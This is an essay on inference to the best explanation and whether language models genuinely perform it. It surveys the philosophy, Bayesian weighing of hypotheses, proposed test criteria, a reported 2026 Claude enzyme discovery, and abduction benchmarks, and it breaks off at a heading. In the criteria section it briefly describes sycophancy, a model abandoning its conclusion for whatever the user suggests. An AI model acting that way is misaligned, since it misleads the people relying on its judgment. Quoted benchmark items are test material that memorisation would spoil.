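# Testing Whether Language Models Infer to the Best Explanation

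## What is inference to the best explanation?

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is a form of reasoning in which someone accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the available rivals do. For example, a doctor might diagnose a torn ligament because a pulled muscle would not explain all the symptoms. Philosophers have studied IBE since the late nineteenth century, often under the name abduction, and many consider it essential to science.

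A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a user asks why a server crashed or why a patient has a fever, a model usually gives an answer that reads like IBE. Many recent models also write step-by-step text before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Researchers measure what models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. People disagree about whether a good score shows inference or only text that resembles it, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what philosophers take IBE to be.

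### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose someone steps outside in the morning and finds the pavement wet. If she had known that it rained overnight and that rain always wets this pavement, she could have deduced that it was wet before opening the door, because those premises guarantee the conclusion. If she had kept count and found the pavement wet after 95 of the last 100 rainy nights, she could infer by induction that it will probably be wet after the next one. In abduction, she reasons from the wet pavement back to the rain, because rain would explain what she sees. She needs no statistics to draw this conclusion, but it isn't guaranteed, since a street-cleaning lorry would have left the same puddles.

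In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the philosopher Igor Douven distinguishes induction, which appeals only to observed frequencies, from abduction, which may use frequencies but also appeals, openly or tacitly, to explanation. New information can undo both kinds of inference, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever else one learns. For example, she may have to give up the inference to rain if she sees that the roofs are dry.

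Scientists sometimes reason the same way. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an eighth planet was causing the deviation, rather than concluding that Newton was wrong. Astronomers discovered that planet, Neptune, soon afterward.

### Peirce, Harman and Lipton

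The word abduction comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) Peirce described it as "framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts". The best-known version of the schema has three steps, which run roughly like this:

1. A surprising fact, C, turns up.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect A.

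Peirce meant "reason to suspect" to be a weak conclusion. On the usual reading of Peirce, people first use abduction to come up with hypotheses, then deduction to draw out testable consequences, and then induction to evaluate the hypotheses. But it is doubtful whether the schema can generate hypotheses. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so whoever uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*).

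Peirce's schema also supports too many hypotheses. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a flame that goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning is combination with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the rival theory that a burning body releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to absorb it. The two theories contradict each other, but the schema gives reason to suspect that each is true.

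Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper, *The Inference to the Best Explanation*, made the inference depend on comparing hypotheses. The reasoner concludes that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other would. Several hypotheses would usually explain the evidence, so the reasoner must be able to reject the others. Harman mentioned some grounds for doing so (one hypothesis may be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or may explain more) but declined to analyse them.

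Even without an analysis of what makes one explanation better than another, comparing explanations lets Harman reject some theories that an older account, the hypothetico-deductive model, counts as confirmed. On that model, a theory is confirmed when consequences deduced from it prove correct. But anyone can take a list of true observations, add an arbitrary claim about something else, and deduce the observations from the combination. The model has to count this combination as confirmed, even though almost any serious rival explains the observations better.

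Harman wrote as if the candidates were already on the table. Peter Lipton, whose 1991 book is probably the most influential treatment since, split IBE into two stages. In hypothesis generation the reasoner produces a limited set of candidate explanations, and in hypothesis selection the reasoner chooses the best of them. Explanatory considerations come in at both stages, since nobody wades through every conceivable cause of a wet pavement. (Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" for the justification of hypotheses, which makes it a near synonym of IBE. Here it means generation and selection together.)

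Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably correct, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but gives almost no understanding. Lipton thought that IBE should mean inference to the loveliest explanation. If it meant inference to the likeliest, it would be true but uninformative, because it wouldn't explain how people judge which explanation is likeliest. Lipton's version makes the substantive claim that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

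Even if scientists tend to judge lovely explanations likely, that doesn't establish that loveliness guides their judgments. They might reach those judgments another way, such as through the probability calculus, and the match with loveliness would be a by-product. Lipton replies with an inference to the best explanation. He argues that the match would be expected if scientists choose hypotheses for their explanatory merits, and that critics need to offer a better explanation of it. Any test for IBE that looks only at which explanation a reasoner picks has the same problem.

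### What makes one explanation better than another

Most philosophers fill in "better" with a list of explanatory virtues. The lists that Lipton and Dellsén give overlap without coinciding, and between them the main entries are these:

- Scope rewards a hypothesis for explaining more kinds of fact. Darwin argued for natural selection from fossils, from differences between species on either side of an ocean, and from the likeness between a human hand and a bat's wing.
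- Parsimony rewards explaining the evidence with as few assumptions or exceptions as possible. Dellsén defines it more narrowly, as positing few new entities or kinds of entity.
- Unification rewards bringing apparently unrelated facts under one account.
- Coherence, which Dellsén calls plausibility, rewards fit with what the reasoner already takes herself to know.
- Analogy rewards resemblance to explanations that are already well established.
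- Precision rewards an exact account over a vague one.
- Mechanism rewards information about how the cause produces the effect, which is where the dormative power falls down.

Other lists are longer. Douven's includes fruitfulness and mathematical elegance, according to a review of his book *The Art of Abduction* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. These may be reasons to like working with a theory more than reasons to believe it. The same goes for testability, which makes it easier to find out whether a theory is true but hardly makes the theory more likely to be true.

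Lipton adds that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good explanation then has to cite something that made the difference. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis tried to explain why so many women in a hospital were dying of childbed fever. Almost all the cases came from one of the two maternity wards. Overcrowding and poor diet could not explain this, because they were similar in both wards. But medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward only. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, deaths fell, and this second contrast also supported the explanation that the students were spreading the disease.

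Parsimony has the most uncertain standing of the listed virtues. Douven's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, warned that parsimony can be dangerous in biology. Dellsén concludes that how far parsimony indicates truth depends on the subject and on what one already knows about the sort of explanation that subject tends to call for. That seems right, so preferring the simplest explanation is not by itself evidence of good explanatory judgment.

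Scoring explanations on a list of virtues may also differ from judging them by Lipton's loveliness. Dellsén reports an example from Katrina Elliott about why people can see very distant stars. One explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the light has had time to arrive. Another is that the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would make the observation fully comprehensible, so they seem to provide equal understanding, but the first is plainly more coherent and less ad hoc.

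### Rivals, including the ones nobody has thought of

Underdetermination occurs when several hypotheses fit the same evidence. A wet pavement, for example, could be the result of rain, a cleaning lorry, a burst water main or a neighbour with a hose, and we can look for more evidence to decide between them. Philosophers worry more about rivals that make exactly the same predictions, such as Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which posits an all-pervading ether. No evidence could distinguish between such rivals. Defenders of IBE reply that two hypotheses can make the same predictions and still differ as explanations, and that relativity is the better explanation because it doesn't need the ether. This reply only helps someone who already accepts that parsimony is a sign of truth.

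Bas van Fraassen's objection, from the 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, would hold even if the virtues were perfect guides to truth. A reasoner can only rank hypotheses that somebody has proposed. If the true one is missing, even the most careful ranking will put a false one first, and the reasoner will accept "the best of a bad lot". This happened to Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each defended a false theory of heredity in the nineteenth century. Nobody formulated the chromosome theory until the early twentieth.

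Adding "none of the above" to the candidates ensures that the set contains the truth, but the new candidate predicts nothing in particular, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. Lipton also argued, more cleverly, that scientists need mostly true background theories to rank hypotheses reliably, and that they got those theories from earlier rounds of generating and ranking. He concluded that a critic who grants that scientists rank well has already granted that they generate well. Dellsén is not persuaded, and offers a good counterexample. Geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift were ranking competently, relative to a mistaken geophysics that seemed to rule it out.

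Other replies change the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton require the best explanation to also be good enough, though it is unclear how good that is, and the false theories of heredity presumably seemed good enough to the people who held them. Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion, so that we infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This is safe but often too weak to be useful. Climate policy, for example, relies on the claim that human activity is very probably warming the planet, and knowing only that this hypothesis is better than the others we have would not support that policy.

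More recent proposals focus on when someone may make the inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, permits it only to someone who has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so it comes fairly late in inquiry. Dellsén likewise wants evidence to accumulate and repeated attempts to find a better alternative to fail before anyone accepts the best explanation so far as true. These replies seem the most useful because they turn van Fraassen's objection into an instruction to look for more candidates.

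Stathis Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the range of candidate explanations. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply that van Fraassen need not show this, because the burden of proof is on defenders of IBE to give reasons for believing that the truth lies inside the range.

### Explanation and probability

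Bayes' rule offers another way of weighing hypotheses. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once one has learned some evidence E:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the evidence. Pr(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. Pr(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Since Pr(E) is the same for every hypothesis, one can compare two hypotheses without it, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and taking the ratio of the two products.

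Here is the wet pavement with some invented numbers:

| | Rain | Street cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of a wet pavement | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Likelihood of dry roofs | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Product after both observations | 0.0095 | 0.04275 |

On the wet pavement alone rain leads by about 4.2 to 1, almost entirely because of its prior. Then the roofs turn out to be dry. That would be very odd after rain and quite normal after a visit from the lorry, and cleaning now leads by about 4.5 to 1. (The last step assumes that, under each hypothesis, the state of the pavement makes no difference to the chance of dry roofs.)

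Some of the virtues are recognisable in the arithmetic. Rain is more probable at first because it coheres better with what people know about their weather, but cleaning becomes more probable because it has greater scope, accounting for the roofs as well. The arithmetic also shows why an ad hoc rescue doesn't help. A defender of rain might add that something kept the roofs dry last night. On the numbers above, this happens on one rainy night in twenty, so the amended hypothesis has a prior of 0.01. It fits both observations well, with a likelihood of 0.95, but the product is 0.0095, the same as for plain rain, because the amendment lowers the prior by the same factor as it raises the likelihood.

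Neither ratio gives the probability that the street cleaners came. Calculating that requires Pr(E), which is a sum over every hypothesis that could have produced the evidence, including those nobody has formulated. If a water main burst in the night, 4.5 to 1 is still the correct comparison between rain and cleaning, even though both hypotheses are false. This is another example of the bad lot problem. Dellsén takes it to show that ordinary IBE can serve as a rough substitute for Bayesian reasoning for comparing hypotheses, but needs much more support before anyone concludes that a hypothesis is probably true.

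Bayes' rule has no term for explanatory quality, and van Fraassen argued that explanatory quality cannot add anything to probability. He reasoned that an explanatory rule is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule. If it instead gives extra probability to the best explanation, anyone who follows it would be open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look fair to that person at the time but together guarantee a loss.

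Lipton saw no conflict between inference to the best explanation and Bayesian reasoning. He suggested that people arrive at their priors and likelihoods partly by asking how well each hypothesis would explain things. Someone who has no figures for rain or street cleaning can still judge that dry roofs fit badly with rain and well with street cleaning. But as Douven explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on the mainstream Bayesian view any coherent set of priors is as good as any other, so someone who assigns high priors to poor explanations on a whim breaks no rule. The advice to favour good explanations therefore needs a justification from outside the probability calculus, and there is no agreed one.

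Douven takes the more radical line and accepts the departure from Bayes. In the version of his rule that Dellsén sets out, one multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis as before, adds a bonus b to the product for the hypothesis that best explains the new evidence, and rescales so that the results sum to one. The bonus makes the reasoner commit faster to whichever hypothesis best explains the new evidence. Suppose that rain and cleaning are the only possibilities, so that their priors are 0.8 and 0.2, and that b is 0.1. After the wet pavement, the probability of rain is 81 per cent under Bayes' rule and 83 per cent under Douven's. After the dry roofs, the probability of cleaning is 82 per cent under Bayes' rule and 86 per cent under Douven's.

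The value of speed depends on the setting. In Douven's computer simulations, agents try to work out a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly. Those that use the explanatory rule tend to reach high confidence in the true hypothesis much faster than the Bayesian ones, but they also reach high confidence in false hypotheses more often. Douven thinks this trade can be a good one, and that exposure to Dutch books, which hardly ever arise in practice, is a minor drawback. But the coin is an unusually easy case, because the "best explanation" is just the candidate bias closest to the observed frequency, and another toss takes no effort. Dellsén points out that real inquiries often have neither feature, and we don't yet know whether the advantage would survive in them.

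In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober extended the sceptical case, arguing that once someone has taken E into account, learning that H would explain E does not raise the probability of H any further. Dellsén replies that even if this is true, explanation could still matter, because explanatory judgments may have helped to fix the probability of H given E. On present evidence, a position close to Lipton's looks the easiest to defend: explanatory judgment helps people estimate probabilities, but the case for then raising a hypothesis's probability further because it explains the evidence is unproven outside simple simulations.

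### From philosophy to test problems

Computer scientists inherited these disagreements along with the vocabulary. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the task. Some researchers give a model a fixed list of hypotheses and ask for the best one. Others ask it to write an explanation from scratch, or to supply a fact or rule missing from a logical theory. The survey sorts this work by Lipton's two stages, generation and selection.

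When a benchmark designer writes a list of options that includes the intended answer, the bad lot in van Fraassen's objection cannot occur. The model then has the assurance that Ladyman and colleagues said a defender of IBE must argue for. A model that must come up with its own candidates has no such assurance, and neither does a doctor or an engineer.

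## What would count as genuine inference rather than imitation?

Suppose a model names two possible causes of a fault, discusses the merits of each and picks one. It may have compared the two explanations, or it may have reproduced the way people write when they compare explanations. The text could be identical either way, so one good answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

### An optimistic reading of GPT-4

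An early study took such answers largely at face value. Pareschi (2023), in *Abductive Reasoning with the GPT-4 Language Model*, interviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT about three cases, much as software engineers in the 1980s interviewed specialists to record their knowledge. In one, GPT-4 had to reconstruct how investigators of an Italian murder got from DNA samples to the man who was convicted. In another, a young man arrived at an emergency room with spreading paralysis. GPT-4 proposed botulism or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and its diagnosis and treatment matched those of the doctors in the real case. The last interview, about the fate of the universe, used the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then assessed that conversation, and researchers in cosmology and astrophysics also gave it top marks.

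Pareschi concluded that these models can generate and assess hypotheses and are more than "stochastic parrots", a label critics use for systems that string probable words together without understanding them. Three interviews can't support a conclusion that strong. The murder had been in the news for years, so GPT-4's training text probably included the solution. Pareschi also did not change the patient's symptoms to see whether the diagnosis would change. Pareschi calls the study preliminary and asks for a quantitative one on many more cases.

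### The stochastic-core argument

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, cite Pareschi's study and come to the opposite conclusion. They hold that language models have a stochastic core (one that works by probabilities) and only the appearance of abduction. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the model writes by repeatedly drawing a token from the probabilities it has learned.
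2. The training text contains a vast number of explanations that people reached by abduction, in the phrases people use to present them.
3. So predicting text well is enough to produce writing that looks like abduction.
4. Genuine abduction takes more. The reasoner needs words that connect to the world, a notion of truth, and some way to check a hypothesis against reality.
5. Next-token prediction supplies none of these.
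6. So models do not perform abduction, even when their explanations are correct.

They illustrate this with a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. A model might mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then add that "based on your description" the battery is the likeliest cause. They regard this last remark as a conversational move that the model has picked up from people. They don't mention that the user never gave a description, which would support their reading. Because the exchange is hypothetical, it shows what imitation would look like but not how often models do it.

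The first three steps establish that explanatory prose is poor evidence of explanatory inference, but they don't establish that the inference is absent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. One way to predict the next word is to work out who did it. Training on prediction could therefore produce a system that infers, or one that has memorised how such novels usually end, and we can't tell which from the training objective alone.

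The word "stochastic" adds little to the argument. A user can remove the randomness from a model's output by setting it to always pick the most probable token, and nobody thinks this makes it a reasoner. Floridi and colleagues also point out that a process can be random under one description and not under another. For example, if a man wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss lands heads, his clothes look random only to people who don't know about the coin. Inference also seems to depend on the level of description. Hypotheses don't appear in a description of a brain that mentions only neurons firing, or in a description of a model that mentions only token probabilities.

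Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Floridi and colleagues grant that a Bayesian network, a program that can compute the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, is "effectively performing IBE". Such a network has no contact with patients and no notion of truth, so by their own account IBE requires neither. The network does differ from a language model, because it has an explicit variable for each disease and a known rule for weighing one against another, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Whether something inside a language model plays the same role as those variables is an empirical question that their argument does not settle.

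The fourth step also counts against people. A doctor who has only read about botulism can still diagnose it, and most of us learned most of what we know about causes from other people's words. People also rely on others to check their inferences. Leverrier inferred Neptune's existence with pen and paper, then wrote to an observatory in Berlin, where Johann Galle found the planet. Nobody denies that Leverrier's part of the work was abduction. Many models can now also run searches and calculations before they answer. Floridi and colleagues reply that needing such additions proves their point, but by that reasoning, Leverrier's need for an observatory would show that he wasn't performing abduction either.

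### The five objections

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, two of which accuse them of being too generous to the models. One is that models do not infer at all, so even comparing them to abductive reasoners makes them sound human. They reply that the comparison is only an analogy, though a systematic one, because the models learned from human explanations. The other is that models' answers are often incoherent. They reply that larger models are more coherent, and that OpenAI has added nothing extraordinary to its successive GPT models apart from scale and broader training data. This is no longer a good description of how developers build models, because they also train recent reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The training of these models therefore favours getting things right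 as well as sounding like people, though that doesn't make them reasoners.

Another objection is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks. Floridi and colleagues compare such a model to a student who has seen so many worked solutions that he can solve any new problem in the same format but fails when the format changes. They also cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless asked for a critique. This is their best reply because it makes a falsifiable prediction, but results from 2023 and 2024 can't confirm that prediction for the models of late 2026.

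Their reply about common sense fits their position less well. A critic might ask how models' explanations can resemble ours in anything but wording if models have no grasp of causes. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model learns a great deal from text about what causes what, in the form of associations between words, but lacks physical experience. But if those associations let a model answer new causal questions, they play much of the role that causal beliefs play in human abduction.

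The last objection is that the argument applies only to models that work by completing text. Floridi and colleagues accept this limit but note that GPT-5.1, a leading model when they wrote, still worked this way, since its hidden reasoning also consists of tokens. They add that if developers later build in an "abduction engine", this would only confirm that earlier models lacked one. This reply makes their conclusion too hard to refute. They also hold that as models improve, the models' explanations become better imitations, so both success and failure count as support for the thesis, and they need to specify a result that would count against it.

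### Function and mechanism

An alternative is the functional view, on which a system infers to the best explanation if its conclusions depend in the right way on the evidence and the available rival explanations, whatever the system is made of. A doctor who suspects a torn ligament, sees a clean scan and reconsiders is inferring, and so is a program that does the same across a wide enough range of cases. An advantage of this view is that it applies the same test to people and models. People would pass it imperfectly, because they overrate simple explanations, as Lombrozo found in experiments, and often hold on to a theory after the evidence counts against it. So on this view, inference has to come in degrees.

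The philosopher Ned Block raised the classic difficulty in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. It would respond to evidence as a thoughtful person does, yet it seems to do no thinking. Nobody could build it, because there are too many conversations to store. But a language model may well have smaller shortcuts that give the right answers on the problems researchers set and could fail on others.

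Some researchers think that whether a model is inferring depends partly on its internal mechanism. On a mechanistic view, a system infers only if it internally represents the candidate explanations and the evidence, and reaches its conclusion by comparing them. Salimi and colleagues warn that higher benchmark accuracy does not necessarily mean genuine explanatory inference, and want researchers to look for the circuits inside models that distinguish abduction from other kinds of reasoning.

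If we had to identify the mechanism behind a conclusion before calling it inference, we couldn't say whether people infer. Nobody can identify the neural circuit Darwin used to compare natural selection with its rivals. People's reports of their own reasons aren't a reliable substitute. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. It seems better to define inference by function and treat the mechanism as evidence. If researchers can see how a model gets from symptoms to diagnosis, they have some reason to expect its diagnoses to depend on symptoms in the same way in cases they haven't tested.

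Some tests instead measure knowledge about inference. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 the introductions of 70 scientific articles. Each model had to break the argument into steps and label every step as deduction, induction or abduction. A panel of three models judged whether each conclusion followed in the way the label implied. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, got 41.4 per cent of its steps right, and GPT-4o got 15.8 per cent. These scores are poor, but labelling inferences badly doesn't show that a model can't make them. People inferred to the best explanation long before Peirce named it, and most would probably do badly at labelling it.

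### Five criteria

These positions suggest five criteria, which together cover most of what people mean by genuine inference. In the earlier car example, suppose the owner adds that the headlights are bright and the engine turns over briskly but never fires.

1. The conclusion changes when the relevant evidence changes. A weak battery would turn the engine slowly or not at all, so a model that had blamed the battery should now look at the fuel or the spark. A failing model sticks with the battery and writes fluently about what cold does to it. A model also fails if it changes its diagnosis on hearing that the car is red.

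2. The conclusion changes when a better rival appears, even if the evidence stays the same. Say the model has blamed a clogged fuel filter, and a key symbol has been flashing on the dashboard all along. Someone now suggests that the immobiliser, an anti-theft device, no longer recognises the key. This would explain the symbol as well as the engine, so the model should switch. It fails if it defends the filter. It also fails if it would have switched to any suggestion the user made, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy.

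3. The conclusion follows explanatory quality and not familiarity. This is difficult to test fairly because common causes deserve a head start. Suppose that flat batteries stop ten times as many cars as immobilisers do, and that the owner's evidence is 50 times as probable if the immobiliser is at fault. Then the immobiliser leads by 5 to 1, and a model that still says "battery" is following familiarity. If the evidence were only five times as probable, the battery would lead by 2 to 1 and would be the right answer. A good test therefore has to state how common each cause is. It can't assume that the model has learned this from text, since people write a great deal about some very rare events.

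4. The ability carries over to invented subject matter. The tester replaces the car with a machine that nobody has ever built and explains how its parts work, so that no car manual contains the answer. A model fails if it can diagnose the car but not an imaginary machine with the same structure. Researchers have run experiments with invented facts for this reason. People would lose marks here as well. Most fail Peter Wason's card puzzle, a test of deduction, when the cards show letters and numbers, and most solve it when the rule is about under-age drinking.

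5. The considerations that produce the answer are the explanatory ones. A model might name the immobiliser because it was option C, and then write an excellent argument from the flashing symbol. Its reasoning trace can't rule this out, because traces don't always report what produced the answer. The tester has to move the immobiliser to another position and see whether the answer moves with it, or else trace the cause inside the model. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would fail.

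Lipton's critics pointed out that a reasoner could pick the loveliest explanation without being guided by loveliness. Each of these tests partly avoids that problem by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. The tests could also show that the stochastic-core argument is wrong. If models only echo common explanations, they should do much worse when the familiar explanation is wrong and when the subject matter is invented. A model that met all five criteria might still lack experience of the physical world, and Floridi and colleagues could still decline to call what it does abduction, but that would be a fairly small reservation for someone deciding whether to trust its diagnosis of the car.

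### Can a model produce a new hypothesis?

A separate doubt is that models can only rearrange their training text, so they can never come up with a new hypothesis. This would be a serious limitation, since Peirce, as Salimi and colleagues recount, called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas". Floridi and colleagues do not go so far. They expect models to suggest some insightful explanations of puzzling results, and they leave the checking to people. (They also credit Pareschi's study with showing that investigators found some of GPT-4's hypotheses novel, but Pareschi reports no such finding.)

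A hypothesis can combine old ideas and still be the product of genuine inference. Darwin formed a new hypothesis by combining Thomas Malthus's ideas about population with what breeders knew about selecting animals. The test for inference is whether the reasoner worked out the hypothesis or had already come across it, and it depends little on whether the hypothesis is new to everybody.

A dispute in September 2026 was about what counts as genuine inference. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its models had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists wrote one brief asking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases,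 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, then searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours with no human input and filed 19 reports for people to review.

During a side investigation, an agent was reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but lacks the genes that normally sit beside CRISPR repeats.

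In Peirce's terms, the agent noticed a surprising fact and found reason to suspect that the enzyme and the repeats belong to one system. Anthropic's scientists later found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, which fits that suspicion. But they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Some biologists therefore object that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out its function, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This objection is fair as a point about IBE, because there is not yet a best explanation of why the repeats are there.

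People also disagree about how much of the work was Claude's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" and Claude wrote and ran the code. Both statements can be true if the agents noticed the pattern by themselves and people led the follow-up. Even then, people had chosen the family of enzymes to search for.

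Mario Rodríguez Mestre is a biologist whose team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years. The team had published nothing on them but had shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. If so, the agent could have recalled the pattern's importance rather than inferred it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

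No one has published evidence that contradicts Anthropic's denial. If the denial is true, the Copenhagen team may deserve credit for being first, but that doesn't weaken the agent's inference, just as Leverrier's inference to Neptune was no weaker because Adams had made it too. On balance, the flat claim that models cannot produce a new hypothesis looks wrong, although this case supports only a modest hypothesis and depends on a company's account of its own product. A cleaner test would be to plant invented arrays and meaningless decoy repeats in a copy of the database and see which ones the agents report.

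## Are models better at recognising a good explanation than at proposing one?

Most tests of abduction use static evidence, given to the model all at once and usually as a short text. Choosing an explanation from a list requires only hypothesis selection. Writing one requires both of Lipton's stages, because a model that thinks of several explanations still has to choose which one to write down. Lower scores on writing would therefore be unsurprising, but it is less obvious how large the difference is and how much of it comes from the way researchers mark the answers.

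### Filling the gap in a story

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced ART, the first large test of this kind. Each item gives two observations in order of time, and the model has to work out what most plausibly happened between them. Here is one item in full (MLK day is an American public holiday, and the odd wording is in the original):

- Earlier observation: "My wife had MLK day off."
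- Later observation: "Then we had a relaxing evening covering on the couch."
- Hypothesis 1: "My wife and I spent the day bicycling at the lake."
- Hypothesis 2: "We did not have time to do anything."

The intended answer is presumably the bicycle ride, which makes use of the day off and gives the couple a reason to rest.

The observations are the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories from an existing collection. Paid online workers wrote plausible hypotheses about what happened in between, and others changed up to five words of a plausible hypothesis to make it implausible. The researchers then kept the pairs of hypotheses that BERT, a language model of the time, was worst at telling apart. This cut BERT's accuracy from 88 per cent to about 69, while people still got 91.4 per cent right. The dataset has about 20,000 pairs of observations and 200,000 hypotheses.

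Bhagavatula and colleagues define the best hypothesis h as the most probable one given both observations, O1 and O2. By Bayes' rule, that is the one with the highest value of

Pr(O2 | h, O1) × Pr(h | O1)

ART's formula is the usual product of likelihood and prior, with both conditioned on the earlier observation. In Lipton's terms, ART therefore rewards the likeliest explanation rather than the loveliest. The ART paper illustrates the formula with Carl, who goes to a shop "desperately searching for flour tortillas" and leaves very frustrated. A rude cashier would be the better explanation for a shopper picked at random, but the better explanation for Carl is that the shop had only corn tortillas. A model can identify that explanation only by considering the two observations together.

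The items do not always require a model to use both observations. A version of BERT that saw only the later one scored 66.6 per cent, about two points below the best result. The answer key is also less clear-cut than a right-or-wrong score suggests. Volunteers who checked 1,000 items found that 22.2 per cent of the "wrong" hypotheses still made a coherent story. Many items are also closer to completing a story than to explaining a puzzle, because they lack the surprising fact that Peirce described. One example, a relaxing evening after a day off, is hardly surprising.

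### Causes, odd outcomes and murders

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is a test of about 21,000 questions about cause and effect. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. The model has to choose whether his fingers feel burnt immediately or the block stays the same. Each question also has a written explanation, in this case that copper conducts heat well. The researchers started with the explanations, taking general statements from a database and asking people to write a cause and an effect that each statement would explain, and then a wrong alternative.

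e-CARE is only partly a test of abduction. Some questions, like Tom's, ask for an effect, which is prediction. The writing task also differs from the choosing task, because the model receives both the cause and the effect and has to state the principle that connects them.

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) gives models unexpected outcomes to explain. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, yet wants to stay and eat more. The model has to write an explanation that makes this outcome more likely, such as that Cameron's partner was excited about sharing the meal and would be disappointed. This task is closer to Peirce's schema because the outcome is surprising.

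*True Detective* (2022) contains 191 detective puzzles, each with its writer's solution. In one, a customer dies in the fitting room of a department store, and a salesman recalls where everybody was. The victim went back into his cubicle at 10:36. One suspect had already left the fitting room, another never tried anything on, and a third was at the cash register with the salesman from 10:50 until after 11. Justin Tanner took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04, so he is the murderer. People solve 47 per cent of the puzzles on average, though the best solvers solve more than 80 per cent.

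MuSR, a benchmark from 2024, includes murder mysteries in which the culprit is the suspect with means, motive and opportunity. In one, somebody kills a dancer with a blowgun dart. Homer owns blowguns and had a motive, but the answer is Clara, because the story places her near the studio and never places Homer there. That inference relies on the genre's convention that the author has mentioned everything relevant, whereas a real detective would still have to ask where Homer was.

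Early scores, now out of date, made proposing explanations look far harder for models than recognising them. In 2019 the best system wrote a valid explanation for 45 per cent of ART items, against 96 per cent for people. In 2022 GPT-2 scored 20 per cent on e-CARE, against 89.5 per cent for people.

### The gap in AbductionBench

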